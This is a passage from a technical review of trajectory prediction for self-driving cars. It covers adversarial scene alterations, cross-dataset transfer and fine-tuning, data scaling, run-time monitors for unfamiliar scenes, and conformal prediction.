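| AutoBot | 1.65 | 14.48 | 14.49 | 14.49 |
| Wayformer | 1.36 | 10.18 | 10.23 | 10.16–10.31 |

As one would expect from an attack, ADAPT's error grew with the size of the permitted alterations, and attacks designed for other networks had little effect on it. The largest alterations designed against ADAPT raised its error by 34%.

The errors of AutoBot and Wayformer grew to about nine and eight times their original size, respectively. Oddly, they barely changed when the permitted alteration was quadrupled or when the attack was designed for a different network. Schumann and colleagues conclude that an attacker might not need access to the predictor in a particular vehicle, because an attack designed for a similar one could work as well. But something common to all the altered scenes may have caused most of the error, regardless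 of the attack. For example, the procedure also smooths the paths, which the researchers suggest may have helped ADAPT in some cases.

A simple control would distinguish these explanations. The researchers could pass the recordings through the same procedure with no alteration, or with random alterations of the same size, and measure the error again. If AutoBot's error still rose to 14 metres, the cause would be the processing, and the result would be weak evidence about hostile drivers. That sensitivity to processing would still be a serious weakness if live tracks were smoothed in a similar way.

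Developers can also add altered scenes to the training data, but Hagenus and colleagues warn that this often makes a predictor less accurate on ordinary scenes. Evaluating this remedy therefore requires testing on both altered and ordinary scenes.

### From a failure to a failure rate

If a predictor fails on an edited scene that could occur on the road, it has a fault, even if the scene is rare. But the share of edited scenes on which it fails isn't an estimate of how often it will fail on the road, because those scenes come from a search for the worst case.

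The share of scenes with a failure also depends on how well the search works. When Bahari and colleagues tried every combination in a fixed list of edits, LaneGCN's predictions left the road in 66% of scenes. When they used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each edit based on earlier results, they found failures in only 40%, although the network was the same and the search took four times as much computing time. A low failure rate may therefore reflect a poor search rather than a robust network.

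To estimate how often dangerous road shapes occur, a developer can take its map of the streets it plans to serve and count the bends that resemble those where the predictor failed. It can then record traffic at some of these bends and measure the predictor's error on real drivers. A map can't show where alterations to past motion will occur, so the developer has to compare them with the live tracker's errors and the range of ordinary driving. If an alteration lies far outside both, the predictor's failure on it is evidence more about deliberate attacks than about everyday traffic.

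## Testing on other datasets

Held-out and edited scenes still come from the same sensors and tracking software as the training data, with maps in the same format, and the same company chose which road users to mark for prediction. In a cross-dataset test, a developer trains a predictor on one organisation's recordings and scores it on another's without further training, which researchers call zero-shot transfer. The place, sensors, labelling and selection of scenes all change at once, much as they might when a robotaxi company enters a new city with a new generation of vehicles.

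Differences in how datasets were recorded make a poor result on a new dataset harder to interpret. If a predictor trained in Pittsburgh does badly on drone recordings from Germany, German drivers may behave differently, but the drone also records cars that a vehicle's own sensors would miss, and the German map may lack details that the network relied on. A company that kept its sensors and map format in Germany would face only the difference in driver behavior. Researchers therefore try to remove differences in format before they measure performance.

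### Making two datasets comparable

A difference in sampling rate can invalidate a comparison between datasets. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 centimetres between samples at ten samples per second, but 60 centimetres at 2.5 samples per second. A network trained at ten samples per second that receives only positions would treat the 60-centimetre steps as movement at 6 metres per second. Researchers usually resample both datasets to the same rate. *OmniTraj* (2025), a predictor of human trajectories, instead takes the frame rate as an input.

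The sampling rate matters even within one dataset. When Schumann and colleagues trained ADAPT on Argoverse 2 with 4.5 seconds of history, its minADE was 0.88 metres at two samples per second, 0.73 at four and 0.86 at ten. Some of this variation may be chance, since training runs vary, but differences of this size could easily be mistaken for an effect of the city.

History length, future length and map content also have to match. *UniTraj* converts its main datasets to the common format shown in the last column.

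| | Argoverse 2 | Waymo | nuScenes | Common form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 5 s | 1 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Future | 6 s | 8 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Distance between map points | 0.2–2 m | about 0.5 m | about 1 m | 0.5 m |
| Size of each vehicle | no | yes | no | left out |

Matching the datasets has side effects. Using two seconds of history moves the start of the prediction in a Waymo scenario from second 1 to second 2, when part of a turn may already be over. Yao and colleagues had a worse version of this problem with five seconds of history. Leaving out vehicle sizes also discards information that a predictor in a real car would have, so scores on matched data can't be compared with those on a public leaderboard.

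The choice of target road users is harder to match. *UniTraj* keeps the vehicles marked for prediction in each dataset, and Waymo's include about twice as many turns as those in the other two. A Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, extrapolates past motion to within 10 metres of the true final position for about 46% of targets in Argoverse 2 and 42% in nuScenes, but only 24% in Waymo. Any predictor is therefore likely to have a higher error on Waymo's targets, whichever dataset it was trained on, so the fair comparisons are again between scores on the same test set.

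### The first comparisons

Gilles, Sabatini and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty estimation for Cross-dataset performance in Trajectory prediction*, tested two leading predictors of the time on four datasets to find out which dataset best represented real driving and would therefore be best to train on. *UniTraj* took up the same question two years later with three predictors and public software. The table gives *UniTraj*'s results for MTR. The error is minFDE in metres plus a penalty of $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the predictor gave its closest path.

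| Training data | Trajectories | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1.8 million | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.0 million | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

On the Argoverse 2 test set, training on Waymo data instead of Argoverse 2 data raised the error by 1.55, and training on nuScenes data raised it by 2.42.

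*UniTraj* also found gaps of this size between cities within a single dataset. With 10,000 samples from each city, AutoBot's error in Pittsburgh was 2.4 after training there, 4.1 after training in Boston and 4.9 after training in Singapore. The gap was much smaller when the network was trained in Pittsburgh and tested in Boston, where its error was 2.7, compared with 2.2 for the network trained in Boston.

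Networks trained on Waymo data transferred better than those trained on the other two datasets. To test whether this was only because Waymo's dataset is larger, *UniTraj* trained AutoBot on 30,000 trajectories from each dataset. The ranking stayed the same, so the variety of Waymo's scenes probably matters as well as their number. Comparing these results with those for the full datasets also shows how much the extra Waymo data helped on the other datasets.

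| AutoBot's training data | Error on nuScenes | Error on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 Waymo trajectories | 4.42 | 4.04 |
| 1.8 million Waymo trajectories | 3.73 | 3.23 |
| 30,000 trajectories from the tested dataset | 3.38 | 2.90 |

Training on sixty times as much Waymo data reduced the error considerably, but training on 30,000 trajectories from the same dataset as the test data still gave a lower error. Part of this advantage probably comes from the model learning that dataset's conventions for labeling tracks and selecting targets, which would not help on the road.

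### Predicting transfer without training a predictor

These early comparisons covered only a few datasets and suggested that some are simply better to train on than others. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) tested 24 datasets to see whether the best one to train on depends on where the predictor will be used. They also tried to predict the best training dataset from the scenes alone.

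Their datasets include recordings from fixed cameras, drones and vehicles, and range from about 4,000 to 576,000 scenes. The researchers resampled all the data to 10 samples per second. They then trained a separate copy of QCNet on each dataset and tested it on the other 23, giving 24 × 23 = 552 pairs. To make this feasible, they reduced QCNet from 7.66 million parameters to 1.35 million. They scored predictions by minADE with six paths over three seconds, the longest horizon that all the datasets allow.

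The scenes were compared using a second network, unrelated to QCNet and trained on all 24 datasets together. It compresses each road user's past motion, neighbours and map into 32 numbers, called an embedding. During training, one part of the network reconstructs the input from these numbers and another predicts the road user's future motion from them, so the numbers must retain information useful for both tasks.

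Each dataset then becomes a cloud of points in a 32-dimensional space. The researchers summarise each cloud as a Gaussian distribution, which needs only an average position and a covariance matrix that describes the spread in every direction. The covariance combines variation between scenes with variation among road users within a scene.

To compare two clouds, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $E$ is the distribution of the dataset used for evaluation and $T$ that of the training dataset, it is

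$$D(E \,\|\, T) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim E}\left[\ln \frac{E(z)}{T(z)}\right]$$

The average runs over points from the evaluation dataset, so the divergence is large when many of these points are very improbable under the training distribution. Points that occur only in the training data matter much less. In one dimension, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, the formula for two Gaussians is

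$$D(E \,\|\, T) = \ln\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_E} + \frac{\sigma_E^2 + (\mu_E - \mu_T)^2}{2\sigma_T^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Suppose speeds average 10 metres per second in two datasets, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 5 in the second. If the predictor trains on the second dataset and is tested on the first, the divergence is 1.61 + 0.02 − 0.5, or about 1.1. With the roles reversed, it is −1.61 + 12.5 − 0.5, or about 10.4. Unlike an ordinary distance, which is the same in both directions, the divergence reflects that a predictor trained on varied speeds is better prepared for uniform ones than the reverse.

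nuScenes and the Waymo dataset have this kind of relationship. The divergence is 358 for training on Waymo and testing on nuScenes, and 36,602 for training on nuScenes and testing on Waymo. *UniTraj*'s results agree with the direction. MTR's error on nuScenes was only 8% higher when it had trained on Waymo data instead of nuScenes, while its error on Waymo more than tripled when it had trained on nuScenes.

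Across all 552 pairs, the rank correlation between the divergence and QCNet's error was 0.811. A value of 1 would mean that sorting the pairs by divergence also sorts them by error. Comparing only the average speeds of the two datasets gave 0.624. Three symmetric measures of the distance between the embeddings gave 0.41 to 0.48, which suggests that the direction of transfer is an important part of what the divergence captures.

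The study also found that moving a predictor from city streets to motorways was harder than the reverse. Some drone datasets were similar to datasets recorded from vehicles, which is useful because robotaxi developers rarely train on drone data.

### How far to trust the correlation

Westny and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.782 to 0.840, almost exactly the interval for 552 independent pairs. But each dataset appears in 46 pairs, so one unusual dataset affects all 46. An interval based on 24 independent observations would run from about 0.61 to 0.91, and the appropriate width is probably between these two. Resampling whole datasets instead of pairs would give a better estimate.

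Even 24 may be too high a count, because five of the datasets are parts of ETH/UCY, the pedestrian benchmark, and their scenes are nearly indistinguishable in the embedding. These five appear in 210 of the 552 pairs. Many of those pairs combine pedestrians with cars, so their divergence is very large and their errors can be too. A measure can correlate highly by separating these extreme pairs from the rest, even if it is poor at comparing one city's traffic with another's. The researchers advise caution about the low errors on pedestrian datasets, because prediction looks easy when pedestrians move slowly and the model is allowed six guesses.

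Their source-selection experiment is a better test because it compares training datasets separately for each target. They chose the dataset with the lowest divergence for each target and checked how well QCNet had transferred from it.

| Rule for choosing the training dataset | Choice among the three best | Average added minADE compared with the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest divergence | 83% | 0.10 m (21%) |
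| Most similar average speed | 38% | 0.34 m (70%) |
| Largest dataset | 21% | 0.98 m (243%) |
| Random | 13% | 2.59 m (667%) |

Choosing by divergence was clearly the best of these rules, and the poor result of choosing the largest dataset shows that no single source is best for every purpose. Some of the choices were easy, however. An engineer would choose one part of ETH/UCY as the source for another without calculating anything, and would do the same with the German motorway datasets. A company that operates in cities would learn more from the results for urban vehicle datasets alone.

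The embedding network had also trained on scenes from every target dataset, which a company evaluating an unfamiliar place could not do. To check whether this mattered, the researchers retrained it without Waymo and two German datasets, then placed those three in the embedding. Their nearest neighbours were sensible, with Waymo close to the first Argoverse dataset, for example. But the two divergences between nuScenes and Waymo fell from 358 and 36,602 to 134 and 968, so the second was about 7 times the first instead of about 100 times. The check therefore supports the general arrangement of the datasets more than the individual values, and it doesn't measure how well the new values predict QCNet's errors on the three excluded datasets.

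The researchers also chose how to estimate the covariance partly by its correlation with the same transfer results, which makes a high correlation more likely. The effect may be small, because the correlation stayed between 0.74 and 0.81 for embeddings with 16 to 128 dimensions. But they tuned the covariance in the same way for each size, so an independent test would require a new dataset, scored after all the settings are final.

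Comparing scene embeddings can't directly reveal a concept shift, because an embedding depends on past motion and the map, not on what happened next. Some of the shift may still show up in other scenes. For example, a city where more drivers stop at crosswalks will have more recorded histories of cars that have already stopped. But a low divergence between two datasets doesn't guarantee that people behave alike in both.

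Despite these problems, a developer with a dozen possible training sets could use the method to decide which few to try first, and then measure the errors directly. The divergence gives only a ranking, so the developer can't use it to predict whether the error in a new city will be half a metre or two metres.

### Forgetting after fine-tuning

When a predictor transfers badly, a developer can fine-tune it by training it further on data from the new place. This may reduce its accuracy in the old place, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Westny and colleagues measured it by comparing the error on the original dataset before and after fine-tuning on another. They used five datasets, which gave 20 ordered pairs.

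Forgetting was greater when the two datasets diverged more, with a rank correlation of 0.729 and a confidence interval of 0.403 to 0.913. The strength of this relationship is uncertain because the interval is wide and the 20 pairs involve only five datasets. In a separate test with the first Argoverse dataset as the target, accuracy after fine-tuning was generally better when the source dataset diverged less from the target. A company that uses one predictor in several cities therefore has reason to repeat the tests for the old cities whenever it fine-tunes for a new one.

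### From Argoverse 2 to German roundabouts

Schumann and colleagues tested how much accuracy fine-tuning can recover after a large change in the data. They trained four networks on Argoverse 2 and tested them on scenes from rounD in which a car is about to enter a German roundabout and may have to give way. They then fine-tuned the networks on rounD, with a twentieth of the usual number of passes through the data, and compared them with copies trained only on rounD. The table gives minADE in metres and the miss rate, both for six predicted paths.

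| Network | minADE, Argoverse 2 only | minADE, fine-tuned | minADE, rounD only | Misses, Argoverse 2 only | Misses, fine-tuned | Misses, rounD only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 3.06 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 69% | 54% | 51% |
| FJMP | 5.81 | 2.61 | 2.02 | 84% | 70% | 65% |
| AutoBot | 5.00 | 1.88 | 1.65 | 83% | 39% | 44% |
| Wayformer | 3.21 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 62% | 19% | 26% |

Without fine-tuning, every network missed in most scenes. Brief fine-tuning removed most of the added error, and Wayformer and AutoBot then missed less often than copies trained only on rounD. Their earlier training on American streets apparently helped in roundabouts once they were also trained on some examples of how cars move there.

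The scores after fine-tuning are probably better than they would be at a new roundabout, because the test scenes are a random subset of rounD and can come from the same roundabouts as the fine-tuning scenes. Testing on a roundabout withheld from fine-tuning would show how much of the recovery carries over to a new one.

The researchers also measured how well each network predicted which drivers would enter ahead of the car already in the roundabout. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen driver who went first gets a higher score for going first than a randomly chosen driver who gave way. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The networks trained only on Argoverse 2 reached 0.966 to 0.984, nearly as good as the 0.974 to 0.990 of those trained on rounD. A network can probably predict this decision largely from speeds and distances on any type of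 road, while the path around the island is specific to roundabouts.

A network can therefore have an average error of several metres and still give a good ranking of who will go first. But the expected calibration error, which compares the predicted probabilities with how often the events happen, was at least 0.26 (zero is perfect) for every network under every kind of training, so a planner could not have relied on these probabilities, even after fine-tuning.

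Accuracy on the original dataset was a poor predictor of accuracy on other datasets. FJMP was comparable to Wayformer on Argoverse 2 but had the highest error of the four networks in roundabouts before fine-tuning. Xu, Cheng and Sester (2026), in *MoCAR*, found the same with a milder shift, from Argoverse 2 to the first Argoverse dataset. Their network, MoCAR, and two competitors, DONUT and DeMo, all had a minFDE between 1.16 and 1.17 metres on Argoverse 2. On the older dataset, minFDE was 1.24 metres for MoCAR, 1.58 for DONUT and 2.03 for DeMo. QCNet was the least accurate of the four on Argoverse 2, at 1.29 metres, but the second most accurate on the older dataset, at 1.55.

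All four networks had larger final errors on the older dataset, although they predicted only three seconds ahead there instead of six. For the test, the researchers calculated velocity and heading from smoothed positions, so the inputs differed in quality from those in training. This difference may explain some of the increase in error. Adding noise to the positions during training improved MoCAR's transfer, which supports this explanation.

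MoCAR describes motion in 1.5-second segments, each relative to the car's position and direction at the end of that segment. A turn is therefore described the same way anywhere on the map, which Xu and colleagues believe helps the network reuse what it has learned. But MoCAR's advantage appeared only when the models predicted six paths. With one path, its final error was 5.14 metres, slightly larger than DONUT's 5.05. The researchers also tested only one pair of datasets, in one direction, so MoCAR's lead may not extend to larger differences between datasets.

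### Whether more data would close the gap

One response to poor transfer is to collect so much driving data that few scenes remain unfamiliar. In the largest published experiment, Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, cut into 541 million overlapping examples. Training loss fell as a power law of training compute, so each doubling of compute reduced the loss by a predictable amount, smaller than the last. Driving in closed-loop simulation also improved with scale.

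Extra computation is best used for both a larger network and more data. In the researchers' experiments, the best number of parameters grew as the 0.63 power of the amount of computation, so 100 times the computation calls for a network about 18 times larger. With the same computation, the best network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. The researchers suggest this is partly because rare driving behaviour requires more examples, which may be a reason to collect more data or to sample it better.

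This is strong evidence that more data and compute improve prediction of the kind of driving that Waymo records, in cities such as San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The loss in Naples might not fall at the same rate, because the power law was fitted to the loss on Waymo's training data, and extra hours in Phoenix add few examples of how people drive in Naples. The 541 million examples also come from only about 6 million separate runs, although that is still a very large sample.

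Pooling datasets adds variety as well as volume. In *UniTraj*, MTR's error on nuScenes fell from 2.86 to 2.27 when it trained on nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo together instead of nuScenes alone. The error fell most for rare manoeuvres, such as right U-turns (from 8.13 to 2.98), but rose slightly for stationary vehicles (from 2.15 to 2.23). The improvement was smaller on the larger datasets, with the error falling from 2.08 to 1.99 on Argoverse 2 and staying the same on Waymo. AutoBot, which has only 1.5 million parameters, became slightly less accurate on Argoverse 2, so a network may also need enough capacity to benefit from pooling.

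But the pooled network's training set included data from all three test datasets. Its scores show that data from other places can supplement local data. They don't measure how well the network would do in a place that contributed no training data. A network can also learn to recognise which dataset a scene comes from, for example by the noise in its tracks, and apply rules that work only for that dataset. It would then do well on every dataset in the pool without learning rules that hold elsewhere.

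Some newer studies do test on datasets outside their training sources. *OmniTraj* pre-trains on a mixture of human-trajectory datasets and tests on others, both zero-shot and few-shot. *RetroMotion* (2025) trains on Waymo data and uses *UniTraj*'s protocol to test on Argoverse 2 and V2X-Seq. This test measures transfer from a single source, so it can't show whether pooling datasets helps.

To test pooling directly, a developer would train the network on all the datasets except one, score it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. To separate the effect of variety from that of volume, the developer would keep the total number of training scenes fixed while increasing the number of sources. Westny and colleagues tested only single sources. They argue against pooling everything by default, because irrelevant data can reduce accuracy and a vehicle's computer can't run a very large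 network quickly enough.

The AutoBot results suggest that a modest number of local recordings may help a company entering a new city more than a far larger number from elsewhere. The advantage could be smaller than in that experiment, because the company's old and new recordings would share sensors, labelling and selection rules. The company can measure the advantage by training one copy of its predictor with the local recordings and one without, then testing both on local streets kept out of training.

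## Detecting unfamiliar scenes while driving, and what the vehicle can do then

Local recordings reduce the number of unfamiliar scenes, but a vehicle will still meet some that the predictor's training data did not cover. Researchers have therefore proposed run-time monitors, which check the predictor while the vehicle drives and raise an alarm when its forecasts may be unreliable.

A monitor can use the scene and the numbers the network computes from it immediately, but it has to wait to compare a forecast with what actually happens. Fully checking a three-second forecast takes three seconds, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 45 metres. Checking only the start of the forecast is faster but less informative. If a car brakes at 4 m/s² when the forecast assumed constant speed, the error is half a metre after half a second and 18 metres after three seconds.

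Most monitors output a score and trigger an alarm when it exceeds a threshold that the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar scenes but causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of unfamiliar scenes caught against the share of familiar scenes that trigger an alarm, for every threshold. The area under this curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

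### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of networks, usually of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points. In the earlier example of a log where every car drives at 10 metres per second, one network might learn "keep the current speed" and another "drive at 10 metres per second". For a car at 15 metres per second, their three-second forecasts would differ by 15 metres, which a monitor can measure immediately.

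*How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?* describes an ensemble of five copies of a network called GRIP++. On recordings of a Chinese intersection, the spread of the five forecasts indicated their error better than the spread from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network. Averaging the five forecasts also reduced the mean error slightly, to 0.389 metres from 0.402–0.408 for the individual copies. But the training and test scenes came from the same intersection, so this result concerns ordinary errors more than unfamiliar scenes.

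In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) tested an ensemble of networks on unfamiliar roads in the CARLA simulator. Each network estimates how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given path, and the variance of the logarithms of these estimates across the ensemble serves as a warning score. The researchers checked the score four seconds before the crash in each of 50 scenes that ended in one. The variance gave useful warning, but the likelihood from a single network did not.

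Ensembles did much worse on Shifts, a dataset of real traffic from six places in Russia, Israel and the United States. Its test set includes two cities that are absent from the training set, as well as rain, sleet and snow. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) lists AUROCs of 52.1% and 50.9% for two ensembles of five networks.

The main weakness of ensembles is that all the networks can make the same mistake. For example, they might all give the same wrong forecast for a pickup towed backwards, like the one in the Phoenix collisions. Running five networks also takes more computation than running one.

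### Density and reconstruction

A density monitor needs only one network. The developer runs the training scenes through the network, records its activations for each one, and fits a probability distribution to them. On the road, the monitor gives a scene a high score if its activations are improbable under this distribution. One such method, which uses a mixture of normal distributions, had an AUROC of 56.8% on Shifts.

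A network's internal values may not reflect what is unusual about a scene, because training favours information that helps predict the logged futures and the network may discard the rest. If the network computes nearly the same values for a tram as for a long lorry, a density monitor will score the tram as familiar.

Reconstruction monitors use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input into fewer numbers and reconstruct the input from them. An autoencoder trained only on familiar tracks should reconstruct unfamiliar ones less accurately, so the monitor uses the reconstruction error as its score. But the error also depends on how complicated the track is, so a smooth track from an unfamiliar city can score lower than a complicated one from a familiar city. On Shifts, the AUROC was 50.0%, the same as guessing.

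### Forecasting the past

De Vita and colleagues have the network forecast something that has already happened, so they don't have to wait for the true future. Their method has five steps.

1. Take a trained predictor and freeze its encoder, the part that converts a scene into internal numbers.
2. Split each recorded history in two. A five-second history in Shifts has 25 positions, so the halves have 12 and 13.
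3. Stretch each half to 25 positions by interpolation, because the networks expect inputs and outputs of that length.
4. Train a new decoder to forecast the later half from the encoder's output for the earlier half and the map.
5. On the road, make this forecast for each new history and compare it with the later half, which is already known. Calculate how strongly the error would respond to small changes in the numbers that enter the decoder's last layer. The size of this response, called the gradient norm, is the score.

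The method doesn't change the original predictor, so the forecasts are as accurate as before. The method had by far the highest AUROC of those De Vita and colleagues compare on Shifts.

| Score | AUROC on Shifts |
|---|---|
| Disagreement among five networks, two designs | 50.9% and 52.1% |
| Density of internal numbers | 56.8% |
| Autoencoder's restoration error | 50.0% |
| Forecasting the past, error itself | 51.0% |
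| Forecasting the past, gradient norm | 71.0% |

The error in forecasting the past was almost useless as a score, but its gradient was informative, possibly because the gradient gives more weight to confident mistakes. If the decoder predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gradient with respect to the predicted position is the error divided by $\sigma^2$, so halving $\sigma$ quadruples the gradient for the same error.

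The labels in Shifts may also lower every method's AUROC. A car driving straight ahead in Tel Aviv counts as unfamiliar even if its motion is indistinguishable from that of a car in Moscow, so a monitor that correctly gives both the same score gets a lower AUROC.

On the first Argoverse dataset, the researchers created unfamiliar scenes by retraining the predictor HiVT without left turns, without right turns, or without tracks whose top speed was above the median. They then tested whether the monitor could detect what they had removed. Its AUROC was 70.3%, 71.3% and 79.2% respectively, compared with 55.2%, 61.0% and 70.8% for the best of three standard methods that used HiVT's internal numbers.

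These results are less reassuring than they look because the withheld manoeuvres often had lower gradient norms than the familiar ones, the opposite of what happened on Shifts. The results also varied more from run to run. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training failed to converge properly after they removed so much data. Whatever the cause, a developer who sets an alarm for high gradient norms could miss unfamiliar scenes that produce low ones.

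In a driving simulator, the same method separated safe episodes from those that would end in a collision one second later, with AUROCs of 96–99.9%. Each check took 3 to 4 milliseconds. But a car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 6 m/s² would still be moving at 9 metres per second after that second.

### Checking forecasts against what happened

A monitor can measure the predictor's error directly once it has observed the actual trajectory. But errors also rise in ordinary driving, for example when traffic becomes dense, so a single large error is weak evidence of unfamiliar conditions. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) proposes a monitor that identifies whether the predictor is in a low-error or a high-error period and adjusts its alarm threshold accordingly.

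Their newer method, which Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, describe, also takes account of how errors follow one another. It groups the errors into blocks and looks at pairs of consecutive errors within each block. For block $k$, it calculates a distance $D_k$ between these pairs and the pairs that are typical of the training data. It then updates a running total:

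$$W_k = \max\{0,\; W_{k-1} + D_k - \zeta\}$$

The offset $\zeta$ is a tolerance for ordinary variation, and the monitor raises an alarm when $W_k$ exceeds a threshold. For example, with an offset of 0.5 and a threshold of 2, ordinary blocks with a distance of 0.3 keep $W_k$ at zero. If conditions change and the distance rises to 1.1, $W_k$ grows by 0.6 per block and passes the threshold at the fourth block. With one-second blocks and three-second forecasts, the alarm would come about seven seconds after the first affected forecast.

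A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens this delay. Guo and Su's method has mathematical guarantees for both, and the developer doesn't need to know in advance what errors will look like after a change. However, the offset must be smaller than the typical distance after the change. With an offset of 0.5, a shift that raises the distance only to 0.4 may never trigger an alarm.

The AUROC was 93% on NGSIM freeway recordings, 89% on nuScenes and 84% on ApolloScape, a dataset of less orderly urban traffic. A monitor that used the likelihood of each moment separately reached 71%, 64% and 58% on the same datasets. Waiting for more evidence improved detection, but the alarm may come too late for the manoeuvre that caused the errors. A monitor that waits is better suited to lasting changes, such as snowfall or an unfamiliar district.

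### False alarms when unfamiliar scenes are rare

An AUROC of 93% doesn't measure how many alarms will be genuine. At the threshold where Guo and Su's monitor caught 95% of the unfamiliar cases on NGSIM, it also raised an alarm in 24% of the familiar ones. The table applies these two rates to sets of 100,000 scenes, each with a different share of unfamiliar ones.

| Share of unfamiliar scenes | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
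|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 12,000 | 80% |
| 1% | 950 | 23,760 | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 23,976 | 0.4% |

The AUROC is the same in every row because it compares one unfamiliar scene with one familiar scene, regardless of how common each kind is. Most alarms are genuine in a test set with equal numbers of both, but about 250 out of 251 are false if only one scene in a thousand is unfamiliar. For half of the alarms to be genuine at that rate, the monitor would have to catch 95% of the unfamiliar scenes while raising an alarm in only about 0.1% of the familiar ones.

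Frequent checks make it harder to limit false alarms. A monitor that runs ten times a second and has a false alarm rate of 1% per check will raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Limiting false alarms to one an hour requires a rate of one in 36,000 checks.

How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. A vehicle that brakes hard at every alarm would be uncomfortable and could cause rear-end collisions. If the alarm only marks a scene for engineers to review later, the same monitor may be useful. In the last row of the table, unfamiliar scenes are about four times as common among the marked scenes as in the whole drive.

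### Unfamiliar scenes and wrong forecasts

An unfamiliar scene can be easy to predict. A parked tram may look unlike anything in the training data, but a forecast that it will stay still will usually be right. In the ControlledShifts tests, simple extrapolation was more accurate on the withheld road layouts than on the familiar ones. Forecasts can also be wrong in familiar scenes, for example when a driver turns off without indicating.

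Monitors that use only the scene as input cannot detect concept shift, such as drivers in a new city stopping less often at the same kind of crosswalk. Detecting this shift requires a monitor that compares forecasts with what happened.

Whether a prediction error is dangerous also matters for planning. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a car predicted to stay in its lane. The planner needs to be alerted if the car turns into the ego vehicle's lane, whereas a turn away makes the forecast just as wrong but leaves the road ahead clearer.

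Their monitor therefore measures errors by their effect on the ego vehicle's plan. A cost function assigns a high value to bad situations, such as being very close to another car. The monitor calculates this cost for $M$ futures sampled from the predictor and for what actually happened, and raises an alarm if the actual cost is higher than nearly all the predicted ones. Because the planner has already drawn the samples, the check takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.

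Suppose a developer wants an alarm when the actual cost falls in the worst 5% of the predictor's own distribution. The monitor draws 60 samples and raises an alarm only if the actual cost is at least as high as all of them. If the cost is not in the worst 5%, each sample has more than a 5% chance of exceeding it, so the chance of a false alarm is at most $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%. Farid and colleagues also prove a bound on missed detections, but the two bounds always add up to 100%, so the second is 95.4% here, which is almost no guarantee. They attribute this to their method of proof and report that both error rates were low in their experiments.

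These bounds cover only the errors from using a limited number of samples. Even with a perfect predictor, the outcome would fall in the worst 5% of predictions about once in every 20 checks, and an alarm would then be correct by the monitor's definition. The monitor also depends on the predictor being reasonably definite. If the predictor gives substantial probability to nearly everything, including a collision, few outcomes will be worse than predicted.

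On nuScenes and nuPlan recordings, this monitor had a higher AUROC than the alternatives Farid and colleagues tried, including a likelihood threshold and an alarm based on time to collision. It can detect a dangerous error before a crash, but only once the dangerous situation starts to develop, which is later than a monitor that uses only the input could detect it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction surrounds a forecast with a region that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. Suppose a predictor outputs a single estimate of where a car will be in three seconds. The developer runs it on 99 calibration scenes it was not trained on, sorts the 99 errors, and takes the 90th smallest, say 2.4 metres. On the road, the software draws a circle of that radius around each predicted position. Under the assumption explained below, the circle contains the true position with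 at least 90% probability.

To see why, we can rank the new scene's error together with the 99 calibration errors. If it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case, it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error, and the circle contains the car. With $n$ calibration scenes and an accepted error rate of $\alpha$, the radius is the calibration error with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. The argument works for any predictor, although a poor one will need large circles.

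The assumption is that the scenes are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. This is weaker than the i.i.d. assumption. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because each card changes the odds for the next.

Driving data often violate even this weaker assumption. If the calibration scenes come from Pittsburgh and the new scene comes from Boston, the new scene's place in the order matters. It can also matter within one city if all 99 calibration windows come from one drive, because they resemble each other more than they resemble a window from the next drive.

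The guarantee is also an average over all scenes. If 5% of scenes are turns, a predictor could cover the true trajectory in 94% of the other scenes and only 14% of the turns, and still reach 90% overall.

Adaptive versions adjust the radius while the vehicle drives. Let $q_t$ be the radius for forecast $t$, and let $e_t$ be 1 if the true position falls outside the circle and 0 otherwise. A simple rule is

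$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a step size $\eta$ of 0.5 metres, each miss widens the radius by 45 centimetres and each success narrows it by 5. The radius therefore stays roughly constant when one forecast in ten misses. Adding up the changes over $T$ forecasts gives

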